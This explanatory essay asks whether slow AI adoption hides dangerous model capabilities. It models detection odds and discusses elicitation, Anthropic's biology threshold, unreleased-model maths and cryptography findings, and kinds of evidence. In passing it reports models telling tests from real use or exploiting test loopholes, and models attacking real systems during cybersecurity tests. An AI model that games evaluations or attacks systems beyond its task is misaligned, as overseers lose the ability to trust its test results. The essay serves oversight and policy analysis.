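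If the testers run 10,000 tests a month for six months, their chance of noticing the ability rises to 45 per cent. But adoption can grow by far more than sixfold. A hundred million uses, which ChatGPT gets in less than a day, raise the chance to over 99.9 per cent, even if users still recognise the ability only 1 per cent of the time. On these numbers, wide adoption is much more likely than testing to reveal the ability, so slow adoption makes it harder to notice.

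The answer changes if eliciting an ability takes expertise. To find a weakness in an encryption method, somebody may have to choose the right mathematical problem, give the model specialised tools and let it run for days. Almost nobody does this by accident, so p might be 1 in a trillion in ordinary use. Even a billion uses would almost certainly not reveal the ability. If experts set up the problem, p might be 1 in 100, and 300 attempts would probably be enough.

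| Who is looking | Uses (n) | How often the ability shows (p) | How often they recognise it (q) | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers using ordinary prompts | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 9.5% |
| The public, early on | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| The public, after wide adoption | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| The public, if the ability needs an expert | 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1% | 0.001% |
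| Experts who know how to elicit it | 300 | 1 in 100 | 100% | 95% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the formula treats each use as an independent chance. If all the testers write similar prompts, they may learn little more from 10,000 tests than from 100.

Even when people notice an ability, they may not report it. If only one in ten do, the chance that the wider world hears about it from a million ordinary uses falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The users most likely to find a dangerous capability may be especially unlikely to report it, since a criminal who discovers that a model can break into banks will keep quiet.

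Safeguards lower p further. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100 per cent when it asked Fable 5 about biology and cybersecurity. The safeguards are meant to block such questions, but as a result a hundred million people could use Fable 5 every day and learn almost nothing about what the underlying model can do in those fields.

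### Abilities that people found later

Outsiders have repeatedly found abilities in models that were already on sale. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google added a short sentence to arithmetic questions telling an OpenAI model to reason step by step. Its score on one set of problems rose from 18 to 79 per cent. In 2023, users found that another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, could play chess about as well as a good club player if they gave it the moves in the notation that chess databases use. The version of GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, which far more people used, played badly.

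These abilities were harmless, but they show how p can jump from almost nothing to a high value once one person finds the right input. They also show a benefit of adoption, since curious users try things that a developer's testers didn't think of. A few thousand curious experts would probably find more than a hundred million people making routine requests, so a developer could keep general adoption slow and still have many skilled people looking by giving them early access.

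Better software around a model can matter as much as a better prompt. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of 100 tasks involving real PDF documents, Fable 5 passed 29.8 per cent in its plain version, 72.7 per cent with a better harness (the software that manages a model's files and steps), and 87.6 per cent with Python programming tools. A tester who had only the plain version would have underestimated what the model could do.

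More computing time also improves results. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that reasoning models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark the longer they think. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, and Patel estimates one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to match that. Aaronson puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. Nobody on a $20 subscription would have seen this ability, even if the model had been public.

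High running costs can give some warning of dangerous capabilities. Patel suggests that giving today's models much more computing time shows what models will be able to do in a few years. A developer that spent $15 million looking for a dangerous capability might therefore find it well before an ordinary criminal could afford to use it. Slow adoption alone doesn't give this warning, because somebody has to pay for the test.

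### The limits of testing before release

Testing before release has become less reliable, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. The report warns that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". One reason is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use or exploit loopholes in the tests, so their results may not show what they would do once deployed.

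They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Several developers faced a similar problem in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The developers added extra safeguards when they released the models, without waiting for proof of danger.

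Tests also cover only some of the ways people use a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that benchmarks may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system does outside the test. An agent that seems harmless in a chat window might do more damage with a company's passwords. The paper also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, so a test that shows an ability gives little evidence of when the model would use it.

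These gaps create uncertainty, but they aren't evidence that any particular model has a hidden ability. If testers run 10,000 tests and see no sign of an ability, they can be 95 per cent confident that it shows in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 uses, assuming that they would always recognise it and that real use resembles the tests. Over a hundred million uses, that still allows up to about 30,000 occurrences. Slow adoption means fewer uses, and so fewer occurrences, while testers keep looking.

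### Anthropic's biology threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold. That judgement shows how much can depend on a few tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 in September, but "with some uncertainty".

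Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another involving rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5.

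Mythos 5.2 also had clear weaknesses. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement but complains that nobody knows what higher score would have changed it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the failures that hold these models back, and doubts such tests would give any warning.

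His doubt seems justified. On the PDF test, a better harness and programming tools nearly tripled the score without any change to the model. A similar gain in biology could make Mythos 5.2 more dangerous without further training, and the November result would then be out of date. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation in its assessment of misaligned models, which is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

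Frequent releases leave less time to test each version, but they offer some protection because the steps between versions tend to be smaller, which lets testers watch a trend. Mowshowitz thinks an improvement as modest as the one in Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

Ordinary use adds very little to this evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the public version, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. How quickly insurers and accountants adopt Fable therefore has almost no effect on what anyone knows about Mythos's ability in biology.

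### Results from unreleased models

Adoption figures contain no information about a model before its release. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model that had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

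OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported.

If we count each family as one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of those it tried. A mathematician with access to it could have picked ten problems at random from OpenAI's list and had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing a result. So this ability wasn't hard to elicit, unlike the one that solved Navier-Stokes. Outsiders had known since September that the model could solve one famous problem, but because they didn't have access to it, they learned how broad its ability was only when OpenAI chose to publish.

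Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography were released in a similar way. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and the US government has chosen two lattice-based standards to withstand future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models helped find a quantum attack on the underlying mathematics that is, in theory, faster than any previously known. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November.

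The attack is not a practical threat. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking the encryption in use would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. But most people had no way to know this while the papers were private. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes clues that included vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings.

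A separate discovery caused more confusion. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. The next day, experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

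Two days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had found them separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. A weakness isn't necessarily a working attack, so the experts may still have been right. But they were judging from public evidence, which left out the most important findings.

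The companies are withholding their methods, which could help attackers, and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders can't work out how long these abilities existed before anyone told them. The companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, when they had previously expected to take several years, which suggests they take the weaknesses seriously.

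This case is good evidence for testing models before release, since the testing gave defenders a head start. It also shows a problem with a request from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that advises OpenAI. The panel asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, because this risks "a two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. That worry is reasonable for mathematics, but breaking encryption is partly a hard mathematics problem, and if developers didn't test for it privately, a customer might find a weakness before anyone else does.

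The panel also asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. For dangerous capabilities, companies might have to keep the prompts secret, but outsiders would still learn from the time and cost how hard an ability was to elicit and roughly who could afford to use it.

### Better evidence than productivity

A test is much more informative than productivity data only if it is likely to detect the ability in question. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a test with a 9.5 per cent chance of detecting that ability finds nothing, the probability falls only to 47.5 per cent, which is little more than the tiny drop that flat productivity justifies. It would fall to about 5 per cent if the test had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the ability.

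Independent testers therefore need a version of the model without the public safeguards, the right tools, enough computing time and people who know the field. They often don't get these. Outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 on the usual benchmarks because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly, and when they tested Fable 5, some of the answers came from the weaker model behind it. But METR was able to test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own assessment of automated AI research.

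Incident reports can reveal things that nobody thought to test for. After its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Productivity figures could not have prompted that change. But an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and a lack of reports may only mean that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet.

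Disclosing internal models most directly addresses the delay between a discovery and its publication. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on its coverage of unreleased models, so some disclosure is practical. The weakness of disclosure is that the developer decides what to include and redact.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity data | Whether AI is changing a lot of ordinary work | Almost no information about a specific dangerous ability |
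| Independent testing | Whether a particular model has a particular ability | Needs access, expertise and good elicitation |
| Incident reports | Failures that testers hadn't imagined | Arrive after the event, and only if someone notices and reports it |
| Disclosure of internal models | Abilities that exist before any customer has them | Depends on the developer's honesty and what it redacts |

Disclosure of internal models would probably be the most useful of these to outsiders, because they can't ask to test a model they don't know exists. A developer could publish the date it first saw a dangerous ability, how much computing time the model needed and which authorities it told, while keeping the method secret.
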